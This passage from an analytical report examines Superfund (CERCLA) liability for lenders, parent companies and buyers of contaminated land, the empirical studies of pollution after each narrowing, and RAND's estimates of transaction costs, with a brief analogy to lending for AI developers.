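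The same ruling protected Shell, which had sold pesticides to the distributor and knew that some spilled during delivery. The government argued that Shell had arranged for the disposal of a hazardous substance, as the paint factory in the example did. The Court held that Shell would be liable only if it had intended the disposal, and that a supplier's knowledge of its customer's carelessness was not enough.

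### The trust fund and its taxes

At many sites, nobody who is liable can pay. CERCLA created a trust fund to clean up these sites. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025) describes three taxes that financed it. In 1995, refineries and importers paid 9.7 cents a barrel on oil. Manufacturers paid between $0.22 and $4.87 a ton on 42 basic chemicals, with a matching tax on imports made from them. Corporations in every industry paid 0.12 percent of a measure of their income above $2 million a year.

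All three taxes lapsed at the end of 1995. The fund had spent the remaining tax money by the end of the 2003 fiscal year, and general government revenue then covered most of its budget. In November 2021 Congress voted to restore the chemical taxes at double the old rates, from July 2022 until the end of 2031. The petroleum tax returned in January 2023 at 16.4 cents a barrel. It rises with inflation, has no end date and is 18 cents in 2026, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 6627*. The corporate income tax has not returned. Two Republicans, Senator John Barrasso and Representative Mike Carey, have again proposed repealing the petroleum tax, according to E&E News' *Republicans revive quest to repeal Superfund oil tax*.

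The restored taxes have raised less than the government hoped. Its estimate for fiscal year 2024 was about $1.2 billion, less than half an earlier forecast of $2.5 billion. Congress also gave the program $3.5 billion in 2021, and the EPA used part of it to clear a backlog of unfunded construction work at 49 sites (EPA, 2024).

Supporters argue that the taxes collect money from likely polluters before those companies go bankrupt. Critics object that the taxes also apply to companies that have never released anything, and that a company might pay the tax on top of its own cleanup costs. The tax depends on how much oil or chemical a company handles, not on how safely it stores its waste, so any incentive for safe storage has to come from regulation or the liability rules.

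### When lenders first became liable

CERCLA has always had an exemption for secured lenders. A mortgage can make a bank look like an owner, and in some states it gives the bank title to the land until the borrower repays. Congress therefore exempted anyone who held "indicia of ownership" (signs of ownership, such as a deed) mainly to protect a loan and did not participate in management. But the law did not define participation or cover what happened after foreclosure.

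*The Law of Environmental Lender Liability* (Burcat, Shorey and colleagues, 1991) compares the first court decisions. In *Mirabile* (1985), a federal judge in Pennsylvania held that a lender was liable only if it took part in a site's day-to-day operations. One bank owed nothing, although it had foreclosed on a closed paint plant, boarded up the windows, shown the building to buyers and transferred its winning bid within four months. The case against another bank went ahead because its predecessor's loan officer had allegedly visited the plant often and insisted on changes to manufacturing and staff.

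In *Maryland Bank & Trust* (1986), a bank foreclosed on a contaminated site, bought it and kept it for nearly four years. The bank refused to clean it up, so EPA did the work and sued. The judge held that the bank was now an ordinary owner, reasoning that if the lender exemption still applied, CERCLA would become an insurance scheme for banks that had made bad loans. Another judge went further in *Guidice* (1989) and refused to exempt a bank after foreclosure even though it had resold the property within eight months. The judge reasoned that anyone else who bought the land at the foreclosure sale would have been liable, so the bank should be too.

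### Fleet Factors and the capacity to influence

Swainsboro Print Works, a cloth-printing company in Georgia, began borrowing from Fleet Factors in 1976. Fleet advanced money against bills that the printer's customers had not yet paid, and took the plant and its equipment as security. The printer filed for bankruptcy in 1979 and stopped production in February 1981. In 1982 Fleet foreclosed on some of the stock and equipment and hired one contractor to auction it and another to remove what was left. In January 1984 EPA inspectors found 700 drums of toxic chemicals and 44 truckloads of material containing asbestos. The cleanup cost nearly $400,000, and the government sued Fleet and the printer's two owners.

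In *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp* (1990), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Georgia, set out a new test for when lenders are liable. The court rejected both the government's argument that any participation in management should make a lender liable and the argument of Fleet, the lender, that only day-to-day involvement should count. It held that a lender was liable if its part in a borrower's financial management showed "a capacity to influence the corporation's treatment of hazardous wastes". A lender could meet this test without making any decision about waste, as long as it could have made one if it chose.

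The government alleged that Fleet had set prices for surplus stock, approved every shipment, decided when to lay off workers and controlled access to the plant. The court said these facts, if proved, would make Fleet liable. Lenders could still monitor any part of a borrower's business and make occasional financial decisions to protect their loans, but the court did not explain how many such decisions would make a lender liable.

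In this ruling, Judge Kravitch predicted that liable lenders would demand better waste handling. But the judge in *Guidice* had predicted that if a little involvement made a bank liable, it would abandon a struggling borrower and call in its loans, whereas a bank with more protection could stay and monitor the waste. Each prediction fits a different stage of a loan. Before lending, a bank can inspect the site and charge for the risk. Once the borrower is failing, it may be too late to renegotiate the price, and the easiest way to avoid liability is to stay away from the plant.

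A few months later, the federal appeals court for the western states took a narrower view in *Bergsoe*. A port authority in Oregon held the deed to a lead-recycling plant as part of a financing arrangement, with rights to inspect the plant and take it back. The court held that these rights were normal for a lender and that liability depended on what the port had actually done. The port had not managed the plant, so it was not liable.

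The Supreme Court declined to hear Fleet's appeal, and the case went to trial, where the evidence was weaker than the government's allegations. In *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp* (1993), Judge Bowen of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Georgia found that Fleet had funded the remaining workers' wages and approved shipments, prices and credit terms. Fleet was liable for its contractors' conduct rather than for these actions, which a reasonable lender would also have taken to sell the leftover cloth. The auctioneer moved several hundred leaking drums and spilled one. The removal company crushed drums with tractors, chopped asbestos insulation off the machinery with hatchets, and was still at the plant more than 18 months after the auction.

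Judge Bowen decided against Fleet using a rule that EPA had issued to reassure lenders after the 1990 Fleet Factors decision. The rule's test for liability was much narrower than the one in that decision.

### The 1992 rule and the 1996 Act

EPA's rule of April 1992 required "actual participation" in management before a lender lost its protection from liability. An unused power to influence the borrower did not count. While the borrower still had possession of the site, a lender became liable if it took responsibility for the borrower's handling of hazardous substances or took over the overall day-to-day running of the business. Financial and administrative control was not enough. The lender could also inspect the site, require a cleanup and renegotiate the loan without losing its protection.

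The rule also let a lender that foreclosed keep its exemption if it had not managed the site beforehand and then tried to sell it. The lender could show that it was trying to sell by, for example, listing the property within 12 months. After six months, it also could not refuse a firm cash offer that covered the debt (Quentel), since holding out for a profit would make it look like an investor.

In *Kelley v. EPA* (1994), a federal appeals court struck down the rule. It held that Congress had left the interpretation of CERCLA's liability section to the courts, so EPA had no authority to define who was liable. EPA kept following the rule when it chose whom to sue, but that policy did not stop a private company that had paid for a cleanup from suing a lender for contribution.

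Congress settled the matter in September 1996 by writing most of the rule into CERCLA. Buzbee (1996), in *CERCLA's New Safe Harbors for Banks, Lenders, and Fiduciaries*, reports that the change passed as part of a spending law several thousand pages long, without public hearings on its wording. Lenders won the protection they wanted while the wider debate about reforming Superfund was still unresolved. The table compares their position before and after the change.

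| What the lender does | After *Fleet Factors* (1990) | After the 1996 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects the borrower's waste handling | Protected | Protected |
| Approves a failing borrower's prices, shipments and layoffs | Liable if this shows it could influence waste disposal | Protected unless it takes over the day-to-day running of the business |
| Takes charge of the borrower's waste disposal | Liable | Liable |
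| Forecloses and promptly resells the site | Trial courts disagreed | Protected if it did not manage the site before foreclosure |
| Forecloses and keeps the site as an investment | Liable under *Maryland Bank & Trust* | Liable |

The 1996 Act protects a lender only from liability as an owner or operator, so a bank that forecloses and sends drums of waste to a leaking dump could still be liable for arranging their disposal. The Act also describes what lenders may do before foreclosure in much more detail than what they may do afterwards. It may protect lenders too much in one respect, because trustees who hold contaminated property lose their protection if their negligence causes a leak, but Buzbee found no matching exception for lenders.

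Buzbee called banks "institutional adjuncts" to EPA because their inspections discouraged pollution at sites the agency had no staff to visit. After liability changed in 1996, banks still had reason to inspect, since contamination could make the land worthless as collateral or bankrupt the borrower. But they had less reason when the loan was short or the borrower had plenty of other assets, so Buzbee expected fewer inspections. Economists later used pollution records to test whether the change in liability mattered.

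### When a parent company is liable

Limited liability normally protects a parent company when its subsidiary causes harm. But in the 1990s, four federal appeals courts held parents liable under CERCLA if they had "actual control" of a polluting subsidiary, according to the law firm Reed Smith (1998). A parent could meet this test by taking part in the subsidiary's general business.

The Supreme Court rejected the test in a dispute over a chemical plant in Muskegon, Michigan. The plant belonged to Ott Chemical, a subsidiary of CPC International, which later became Bestfoods. CPC had chosen Ott's board and put its own people in senior jobs. Caddell, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, notes that G.R.D. Williams, a CPC employee, played a large part in dealing with the plant's environmental risks. The trial judge held CPC liable on these facts, but an appeals court reversed him.

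The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Bestfoods et al* (1998) sets out two ways a parent company can become liable. The older one is piercing the corporate veil, which means disregarding the legal separation between the companies. A court can do this when the parent has misused the subsidiary, for example to commit fraud, and the parent then owes what the subsidiary owes. CERCLA did not make this easier, and owning the shares or controlling the board is not enough. Cannon and Michaels (2003) note in *US v. Bestfoods Postscript* that nobody had challenged the lower court's refusal to pierce CPC's veil. The justices therefore concentrated on the second way.

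A parent is also liable for its own conduct if it operates the polluting plant. To count as an operator, it must "manage, direct, or conduct operations specifically related to pollution", such as waste disposal or decisions about environmental compliance. Running the subsidiary's general business does not make the parent an operator, and neither do normal investor activities such as monitoring results, approving budgets and setting general policies.

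Directors who sit on both boards might be acting for either company. The Court presumed that they act for the subsidiary when they make its decisions. The parent could still be liable if such a director departed far from normal corporate practice and acted for the parent at the plant, if the parent ran the plant jointly with the subsidiary, or if someone who worked only for the parent managed the plant. Williams had no job at Ott, so the Court sent the case back to examine more closely what Williams had done at the plant.

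This rule can favor a parent company that stays out of its subsidiary's operations, even when the parent's decisions make a leak more likely. Suppose one parent cuts its subsidiary's budget so far that the plant can't afford safe storage, while another sends its own engineer to take over waste disposal. The second parent has done more to prevent a leak, but it is more likely to be liable for one. The Illinois Supreme Court addressed conduct like the first parent's in *Forsythe v. Clark USA Inc* (2007), after two workers died in a refinery fire. Applying state negligence law and drawing on *Bestfoods*, it held that a parent could be liable if it imposed a budget strategy in disregard of the subsidiary's own interests and injury was foreseeable. Setting a budget was not enough by itself.

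### Why a later owner has to pay

The present owner of a contaminated site is liable even if the pollution happened decades before the purchase. In *New York v. Shore Realty* (1985), a company bought a Long Island site for housing, knowing that tenants had stored chemical waste there. A federal appeals court held the company liable although it had not owned the site when the waste arrived. Without this rule, a polluter could sell the land and leave EPA with no solvent owner to sue, while the buyer kept a site that had become valuable because the public paid to clean it up.

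Governments that acquire land involuntarily are generally exempt from Superfund liability. Emanuel County took over the Swainsboro plant in 1987 because of unpaid taxes and did not become liable for the drums.

In 1986 Congress added a defense for innocent landowners. A buyer must show that it made "all appropriate inquiry" into the site's history and still did not know, or have reason to know, about the contamination. In practice, buyers hire a consultant to inspect the land, search old records and interview past owners. The buyer must also take due care with any hazardous substances it later discovers.

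The defense might protect a buyer that investigated and found no contamination, but not one that found contamination and bought the land anyway. Before buying, a company that found contamination could ask EPA for an agreement not to sue, or abandon the purchase. Many former industrial sites stayed empty partly for this reason, though economists disagree about how much liability contributed.

Congress changed the rule for purchases after January 11, 2002. A buyer who knows about contamination can now avoid liability as a "bona fide prospective purchaser" if all the dumping took place before the purchase, the buyer investigated the site first, and the buyer has no close family, corporate or financial ties to a liable party. After the purchase, the buyer must take reasonable steps to stop leaks, prevent new ones and keep people away from the contamination. It must also report discoveries as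 the law requires, give cleanup crews access and obey any restrictions on land use.

If EPA cannot recover all its cleanup costs from anyone else, the government can claim part of the value of the buyer's property. The claim is limited to the unrecovered costs or the increase in value from the cleanup, whichever is smaller.

Ashley II, a developer in Charleston, South Carolina, lost this protection after buying part of an old fertilizer site. It had investigated the site before the purchase, but it left contaminated drainage pits unfilled for too long. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that this was not appropriate care and upheld a decision holding Ashley responsible for 5 percent of the cleanup costs. PCS Nitrogen, the successor to an earlier owner, was responsible for 30 percent.

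### When a buyer inherits a company's liability

A company can also inherit liability without buying any polluted land. If it merges with a polluter, the combined company owes what the polluter owed. If it buys the polluter's shares, the polluter remains liable and becomes the buyer's subsidiary, so the *Bestfoods* rules apply. A company that buys only the polluter's assets, such as its machines and patents, normally does not take on the liability.

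Traditionally, a company that buys another's assets is liable for the seller's debts only if it agreed to take them on, the sale was really a merger, the buyer is merely the old company under a new name, or the sale was meant to defraud creditors. The second and third conditions usually depend on whether the same people own the company before and after the sale. Under CERCLA, some courts once used a broader test that made a buyer liable if it kept the same employees, products and customers. Several abandoned that test after *Bestfoods*, because the Supreme Court had warned against reading CERCLA to change ordinary corporate law unless Congress had clearly done so.

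### How the test of control changes behavior

For lenders and parent companies, the basis for liability moved from the power to influence pollution toward actual involvement in it. Under *Fleet Factors*, a lender had reason to give up its powers over a borrower to avoid liability. Under the 1996 Act, it can keep those powers as long as it does not take over waste disposal or the business. The 2002 rules for purchasers instead encourage action, because a buyer that does nothing about a leak can lose its protection.

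Lenders also have a clearer exemption than shareholders do. Suppose an investor wants to fund a chemical company and approve its annual budget. A secured lender can rely on the 1996 Act's detailed list of permitted activities, while a shareholder has to rely on general corporate law and a court's view of normal oversight. Buzbee therefore expected some investors to lend money to polluting companies instead of buying their shares. The Act did not settle how to treat a loan with an option to buy shares later, which would give the investor a lender's protection at first and a share of the profits if the business did well.

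## What happened to pollution when Superfund liability was narrowed

The 1996 Act protected lenders, the *Bestfoods* ruling of 1998 protected parent companies, and the 2002 rules protected buyers of contaminated land. Each change affected some factories much more than others, so economists could compare the two groups before and after it to test whether liability had been holding pollution down. If pollution rises by 10 percent at the affected factories and by 4 percent at the rest, they attribute the 6-point difference to the legal change. This is valid only if pollution would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups.

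Most of these studies use the Toxics Release Inventory, an EPA database of factories' own annual reports of how many pounds of each listed chemical they release. Superfund cleanups mainly concern waste in the ground, so researchers usually leave out air emissions or use them as a check. The totals include routine disposal, such as burying waste in a landfill, so the studies are better evidence about everyday pollution than about accidents.

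### Lenders after the 1996 Act

Until 1996, the broad *Fleet Factors* test bound the federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, which make up the Eleventh Circuit. Banks elsewhere faced a narrower test or no settled one, so the 1996 Act made the most difference in those three states. Bellon used this difference to study lender liability. The study matched EPA's pollution data to confidential Census records on each plant's workers, costs and output. It covers 3,400 plants owned by 1,200 companies between 1992 and 1999. Only 250 of the plants were in the Eleventh Circuit.

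In the 2021 version of the study, on-site releases of the kind Superfund covers rose by 13.7 percent at the Eleventh Circuit plants relative to the others. The share of plants that broke hazardous-waste rules rose by 2.5 percentage points, an increase of about 21 percent over the average of 11.9 percent. The abstract gives a figure of 17.54 percent for violations, but that figure was calculated for the chance that a plant released a given chemical on site at all.

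Plants also did less to prevent pollution. The 2021 version reports that they became 37 percent less likely to change their production processes to reduce waste. In the 2026 version, Bellon reports that investment in abatement, meaning technology that reduces pollution, fell by 14.7 percent. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the newer one is safer to rely on. The 2021 version found no change in production and about 2 percent more employment, while the 2026 version reports small effects on both.

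An economic boom in the Southeast is an unlikely explanation for this pattern, because busier factories would also have emitted more into the air. Air emissions, which create no Superfund liability, fell by a negligible 0.3 percent. Taxes, growth, unemployment and state budgets also did not diverge from those of other states. The gap in pollution began to open while Congress was debating the Act and widened after it passed, which is consistent with the Act having caused it.

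The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. On average, plants released only 12 percent of their chemicals on site, so most of the figures are zeros. Zero has no logarithm, so Bellon, like almost all researchers who use this database, adds one pound to every figure before taking logs. A chemical that goes from zero to 500 pounds raises the measure by ln(501), or 6.2. The share of chemicals that plants released on site rose by 2.1 percentage points, and 0.021 × 6.2 is 0.13. New releases of 500 pounds each would therefore account for an effect of 13 percent, even if no existing release grew. If the study had measured waste in tons and added one ton to every figure, the same releases would have produced an effect of about half a percent.

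The 13.7 percent figure therefore does not measure the increase in pounds of waste. The finding that plants began releasing more chemicals on site does not depend on the unit, and it also suggests that pollution rose.

Another weakness is that the Act mainly affected a single circuit, so anything else that changed land pollution in those three states after 1996, such as a new policy at EPA's regional office, would look like an effect of the Act. Bellon calculated the margin of error in several ways and got similar results, but three neighboring states still provide only one test of the Act's effect. The result for violations is also fragile, because it changes sign if the analysis doesn't account for trends over time.

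Lender liability also changed before 1996. EPA's 1992 rule gave lenders some protection until a court struck it down in 1994. If lenders had relied on the rule, they should have become stricter after the ruling, but pollution in the Eleventh Circuit did not visibly diverge between 1992 and 1994. Lenders may have had too little time to react, since a bill to protect them reached Congress in February 1995.

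### How lenders seem to have influenced borrowers

The 2021 version had no good data on loans, so Bellon inferred how lenders behaved from the kinds of plants that polluted more after the Act. The table shows how much more on-site releases rose in each group than at other Eleventh Circuit plants.

| Group | Additional change in on-site releases |
|---|---|
| Companies with large non-financial liabilities, including expected cleanup costs | +20% |
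| Chemicals that cause cancer | +17% |
| Companies with high debt | +16% |
| Companies closer to bankruptcy | +14% |
| Younger companies | −9% |

Lenders had the most reason to watch companies that were close to failing, handled toxic chemicals or had a lot of debt. A bank is more likely to end up with the property of a borrower that is close to failing, and toxic chemicals are more likely to bring in the EPA. A company with a lot of debt also finds it hard to do without its lenders, so it has to accept their conditions. Lenders had less reason to watch younger companies, which tend to have newer equipment and less old waste.

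Companies near bankruptcy differ from healthy ones in other ways too, and may simply have been the quickest to cut spending on waste disposal once monitoring stopped.

The 2026 version adds evidence on the loans. Lenders with more exposure to cleanup costs charged less favorable prices, and Bellon suggests they may also have used shorter loans to monitor borrowers. A bank has far more chances to object when a factory must renew its loan every year than when the loan lasts ten years.

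A higher interest rate makes a borrower more careful only if taking care can lower the rate, and the same is true of a cloud host's fee. Factories would have a reason to store solvent safely if lenders charged more to those that stored it badly, but not if lenders charged every factory in Georgia the same extra interest.

Better loan data come from a ruling that reduced what lenders could expect to recover from a failing polluter. In 1985 the Supreme Court had let a bankrupt polluter discharge a cleanup obligation like an ordinary debt, which left more money for its lenders. In July 2008 a federal district court ordered Apex Oil to clean up pollution under a different law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, and held that this obligation survived bankruptcy.

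Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, & Pollution Prevention Activities*, studied how 563 listed companies responded to the ruling. They compared heavy polluters with other companies, separately for those more and less likely to default. Among those more likely to default, the heavy polluters' bonds lost about 2 percent in the three days around the ruling. Their interest rates then rose by roughly 28 percent more than those of comparable companies, which cost the average heavy polluter another $54 million a year. Their plants took more steps to prevent pollution and released about 40 percent less of the chemicals covered by the ruling into land and water, although this estimate also relies on adding one pound to every figure. Heavy polluters with a low risk of default showed no significant change in borrowing costs or releases.

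The financial crisis could also explain these results, since it reached its worst point two months later, when banks everywhere were raising the price of risky loans and factories were cutting output. But Chen and colleagues report that bond and share prices moved in July, before that point, and that releases of chemicals outside the ruling did not fall. They also compared plants that belonged to the same parent company in the same year, which removes much of the crisis's effect on the company as a whole. This evidence makes the direction of the effect credible, but its size is hard to measure during a recession.

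After the Apex ruling, a lender could lose at most the amount of its loan, whereas a lender liable under Superfund could owe far more. Lenders reacted even to the smaller threat, which suggests that governments can influence them without making them liable, by giving cleanup costs priority over loans when a company fails.

### Parent companies after *Bestfoods*

A parent company has more control over a subsidiary than a bank has over a borrower, and it usually knows more about what happens at the plant. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, tested whether subsidiaries polluted more once their parents were better protected. Before *Bestfoods* in 1998, some federal appeals courts used the "actual control" test or an even broader one based on the ability to control a subsidiary, while others already used a narrower test. *Bestfoods* therefore increased protection mainly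 for parents in circuits that had used the broader tests.

The study covers 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each. It compares plants in one group of circuits with plants in the other that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, releases to the ground rose by 5 to 9 percent more at the plants whose parents had gained protection. Those plants also made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to their equipment and production processes to reduce pollution. They kept up cheaper measures such as better record-keeping, and neither output nor employment changed measurably.

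The increase came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries, as expected from the judgment-proof problem. A subsidiary that can pay for its own cleanup doesn't need its parent's money, so a ruling about the parent's liability changes little. If a cleanup would cost $30 million, a subsidiary with $100 million of assets pays the whole bill whether or not its parent is liable. If the subsidiary has only $5 million, who pays the other $25 million depends on whether the parent is liable.

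Pollution also rose more where the parent was in financial trouble or already had environmental liabilities, and where executives' pay rewarded risk-taking. The shares of parents with the most to gain rose by about 1 percent around the oral arguments in *Bestfoods*, which suggests that investors expected those companies to benefit. Subsidiaries became more likely to have a high-risk credit score, although Akey and Appel could not show that more of them went out of business.

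This is stronger evidence than the lender study in one respect, because the ruling changed the law in several circuits at once. But the study compares plants with the same parent. If a parent moved its dirtiest work to a plant in another circuit, pollution would fall at the first plant and rise at the second, and both changes would look like effects of the ruling even though the total stayed the same. Output at the affected plants stayed steady, which makes this less likely, but a company could still have moved a small amount of very dirty work without much effect on output.

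The studies cover different plants, years and changes in the law, so the larger figure for lenders, 13.7 percent, doesn't show that banks restrained pollution more than parent companies did. Parents also still had a good deal to lose after *Bestfoods*, since a parent loses its investment when its subsidiary goes bankrupt.

### Why protecting buyers may have reduced pollution

The 2002 reform also narrowed liability, by protecting buyers of contaminated land, but *Redeploying dirty assets* (Chen 2025) found that it reduced toxic emissions, mainly at companies with weak finances and few assets. The paper also found that the reform lowered companies' risk of bankruptcy and raised their value.

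Chen's explanation is that the reform gave polluters more to lose. Suppose a company has $10 million in other assets and an old factory site that needs a $30 million cleanup. Before 2002, it might have found no buyer, because whoever bought the site could have owed the $30 million. With buyers protected, the company might sell the site for $8 million, which would leave it with $18 million to lose instead of $10 million. A precaution that makes a ruinous spill at another of its plants one percentage point less likely would then save it $180,000 on average, up from $100,000. Earlier research supports the first step of this argument. *Environmental Liability and Redevelopment of Old Industrial Land*, by Sigman, reviews studies that found that liability lowered land prices.

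The reform weakened deterrence only slightly because polluters remained liable. It protected buyers who had not caused the contamination and could no longer prevent it. The lenders and parent companies that gained protection in the 1990s, by contrast, could still influence waste handling at working factories.

Buyers' fear of liability made contaminated land hard to sell, which gave an owner or lender that might want to sell a site a reason to keep it clean. *Creditor Control of Environmental Activity*, an earlier conference poster by Chen, looked at companies that had recently broken a loan condition, which gives the lender much more influence over the borrower. After the reform, pollution at those companies rose by 14 to 25 percent in the industries where buyers gained the most protection, but changed little at other companies. Chen interpreted this to mean that lenders worried less about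 contamination once they could sell a dirty site anyway.

These two results are hard to reconcile fully because companies that break loan conditions also tend to have weak finances. The published paper is the better guide to the reform's overall effect. But if both results hold, protecting buyers made owners more careful and their lenders less careful, and the net effect depended on whether the owner or the lender was in charge.

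### Where companies put their riskiest work

Companies can respond to liability by moving a dangerous activity instead of making it safer. The earliest evidence comes from state versions of Superfund, only some of which made polluters strictly liable. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) found that strict liability reduced both the number and the severity of accidental releases. But in states with strict liability, smaller firms had more releases. One explanation is that small firms specialized in riskier processes because they had less to lose. The number of small firms did not necessarily grow, so there is no sign that many were set up just to avoid liability.

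The finding of an overall reduction depends on a statistical correction. States with more spills may have been more likely to adopt strict liability, which would make the rule look harmful in a simple comparison. In an earlier version of the paper, Austin and Alberini (2001) found a reduction only when they modeled the states' choice of rule together with the spills, so the result depends on how well they modeled that choice. In a separate study, *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, Alberini and Austin found that small firms caused a disproportionate number of spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine under strict liability. The liability rule made no difference to the number of spills of chlorinated and similar solvents.

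Large companies can get some of the same protection by placing a plant in a subsidiary, or in a subsidiary of a subsidiary. In 2013 Dow Chemical had 33 US subsidiaries arranged in five layers. *Sweeping it under the rug* (Lee and Bansal, 2024) examined 7,400 sites belonging to the 67 largest US chemical groups. After allowing for differences such as size and industry, a site that the parent ran directly had a 14.4 percent chance of being a heavy polluter, compared with 20.8 percent for a site four layers down. The pattern was stronger for groups headquartered in states that spent more on environmental protection and inspected more often.

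They then followed 1,186 polluting plants from 2010 to 2019. Each additional layer between a plant and its parent company was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions, according to a summary by the Strategic Management Society. At that rate, a plant with two more layers would emit almost twice as much.

This is a correlation, and it does not come from a change in the law. Companies choose their own structures, and Lee and Bansal acknowledge that a group might keep management near the top and production lower down because it is easier to run that way. Head office may also pay less attention to distant plants. Lee and Bansal's figures include air emissions, so Superfund liability can be only part of the explanation. The link with strict home states is more suggestive, because ordinary management reasons would apply equally in lenient states.

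Selling a plant can have a similar result. *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2025) found that companies under environmental pressure sold polluting plants to companies under less pressure, often ones with which they already had supply contracts or joint ventures. Pollution did not fall after the sale, but the sellers' environmental ratings improved. The pressure studied was broader than legal liability, but the pattern still matters for any rule that makes a rich company pay for its partners' accidents, because the company can sell its stake in a dangerous plant and keep doing business with it.

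### Which model of lender liability fits the evidence

Pollution rose after the 1996 Act protected lenders, whereas Pitchford's model implies that such protection makes loans cheaper and borrowers more careful. The increase was larger among companies with more debt, which fits the rival models in which a lender with enough bargaining power can insist on precautions. The response to the Apex ruling also fits those models. Interest rates and pollution prevention rose together, though in Pitchford's model a higher repayment makes an owner less careful. Lenders evidently knew more about their borrowers' waste, or could do more about it, than Pitchford's model assumes.

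But no study examined lenders that were certain to pay the full cost of an accident. Before 1996, a bank in Georgia faced a vague legal test and an agency that generally followed its own, more lenient rule when deciding whom to sue. The share of cleanup costs it could expect to pay was probably small, which is closer to the partial liability Pitchford favored than to full liability. The evidence shows that a moderate threat of liability restrained pollution, but not whether a much larger threat would have restrained it more or done the damage Pitchford predicted.

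Cleanup costs were also modest. An average cleanup cost about $30 million in 1995 by the estimate Bellon uses, or $43 million by the one in Akey and Appel. The average plant in the lender study produced $244 million worth of goods a year, so many owners could have paid for a cleanup themselves, and a lender could cover the risk by charging more interest. A 1 percent annual risk of a $30 million bill costs a lender $300,000 a year on average, which it could recover by adding a third of a percentage point to the interest rate on a $90 million loan. The same risk of a $200 billion AI catastrophe would cost $2 billion a year, and to recover that with the same surcharge, the lender would need to lend the developer $600 billion.

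A lender in that position might refuse the loan. Production hardly changed when the 1996 Act protected lenders, which suggests that few had been refusing to lend, so the Act offers no evidence on this. Lenders could also inspect a factory's drums and read its pollution reports every year, but inspections and reports would reveal little about a type of AI accident that had never happened.

Even Superfund claims in the billions can fail to deter pollution or make polluters pay in full. EPA sought $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from the mining company Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. Akey and Appel report that all three filed for bankruptcy and that EPA recovered only a fraction of its claims.

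## What Superfund's wide liability cost

Collecting cleanup money was expensive even when the liable companies were solvent. The companies and their insurers paid lawyers, consultants and their own staff to argue over who owed what. These expenses are called transaction costs, as distinct from money spent studying and cleaning up a site. *Fixing Superfund* (Dixon 1994), a RAND report, estimates that private companies had spent about $11.3 billion at Superfund sites by the end of 1991, of which 36 percent, or roughly $4.1 billion, went to transaction costs.

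Two earlier RAND studies found that transaction costs took 32 percent of what liable companies spent through 1991 and 88 percent of what insurers spent from 1986 to 1989. The combined share is much closer to 32 percent because insurers accounted for less than a tenth of the spending.

### How RAND measured the cost

*Superfund and Transaction Costs* (Acton, Dixon and colleagues, 1992) examined four insurers and five industrial companies, each with annual revenue of more than $20 billion. The industrial companies spent 19 percent of their Superfund money on transaction costs. *Private-Sector Cleanup Expenditures and Transaction Costs at 18 Superfund Sites* (Dixon, Drezner and Hammitt) surveyed companies with revenue below $20 billion to find out whether smaller companies spent a larger share on transaction costs.

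RAND picked 18 Superfund sites at random from 46 where private companies had probably spent substantial sums. About 3,600 parties were potentially liable at these sites. RAND approached 251 companies, and 108 reported what they had spent since 1981, including the time of their own staff. RAND counted legal work as a transaction cost, along with engineering studies done without government approval, which often repeated EPA's work so that a company could dispute it.

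The 108 companies had spent $134 million, only 21 percent of it on transaction costs. But RAND had deliberately oversampled companies responsible for a lot of the waste, and these tend to spend a smaller share on lawyers. It used a statistical model to estimate spending by everyone else at the sites, which raised the share to 32 percent, with a margin of error running from 20 to 44 percent. That 32 percent is the best-known figure for Superfund's wasted spending, and it depends heavily on estimates for companies that RAND never surveyed.

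The share varied greatly with the size of the company.

| Company's annual revenue | Share of its spending that went on transaction costs |
|---|---|
| Less than $15 million | 60% |
| $15 million to $100 million | 60% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 15% |
| $1 billion to $20 billion | 19% |
| More than $20 billion (earlier study) | 19% |

Larger companies spent a smaller share of their Superfund money on transaction costs, mainly because they were usually responsible for more of the waste. A company needs a lawyer whether it sent ten drums or ten thousand to a dump. If a small company pays $60,000 in legal fees to settle a $40,000 share of the cleanup, transaction costs are 60 percent of its spending. If a large company pays $2 million in legal fees and $10 million for cleanup, they are about 17 percent.

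*Legal Expenses for Cleanup-Related Activities of Major U.S. Corporations* (1994), a survey by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found a similar pattern among 367 of the largest US corporations. The typical company with no more than a trivial role at any site spent 46 percent of its Superfund money on legal costs, compared with 28 percent for companies with a major role at three or more sites.

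Some higher estimates came from averaging companies' percentages without accounting for how much each company spent. Suppose one company spends $9,000 on lawyers and $1,000 on cleanup, and another spends $1 million on lawyers and $9 million on cleanup. The average share spent on lawyers is 50 percent, but only about 10 percent of the total money went to them. A paint industry association made this mistake when it reported that 71 percent of its members' Superfund spending had gone to transaction costs. The correct figure for claims its members had settled was 35 percent.

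Transaction costs also come early. Companies argue about who is liable before cleanup starts, and most of the cleanup money is spent later. Dixon and colleagues estimated that transaction costs made up 51 percent of spending before the first full study of a site, 39 percent from then until cleanup work began, and 20 percent afterwards. Construction was complete at only two of the 18 sites, so RAND expected the share to fall as cleanups advanced. Dixon estimated that transaction costs would eventually make up between 23 and 31 percent of all private spending, including insurers'.

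The Congressional Budget Office reached a lower figure by including government spending. In *Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act*, Acton (1995) testified for the office that transaction costs took 27 percent of all federal and private spending on Superfund, or about $1.2 billion a year. Private companies paid some $900 million of that. Acton, who had also worked on RAND's first study, criticized the second because half of its sites had more than 50 liable parties. A typical selection of 18 Superfund sites would have included two or three with that many. But the Budget Office had little new data, and it calculated private transaction costs as a fixed percentage of its estimate of cleanup spending.

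### Why insurers spent so much on lawyers

For decades, most US corporations bought general liability policies that covered injuries and property damage arising from their business. When Superfund made companies pay to clean up waste they had dumped in the 1950s and 1960s, they filed claims on the policies they had held in those years. Insurers had set the premiums without expecting such a law, and many refused to pay.

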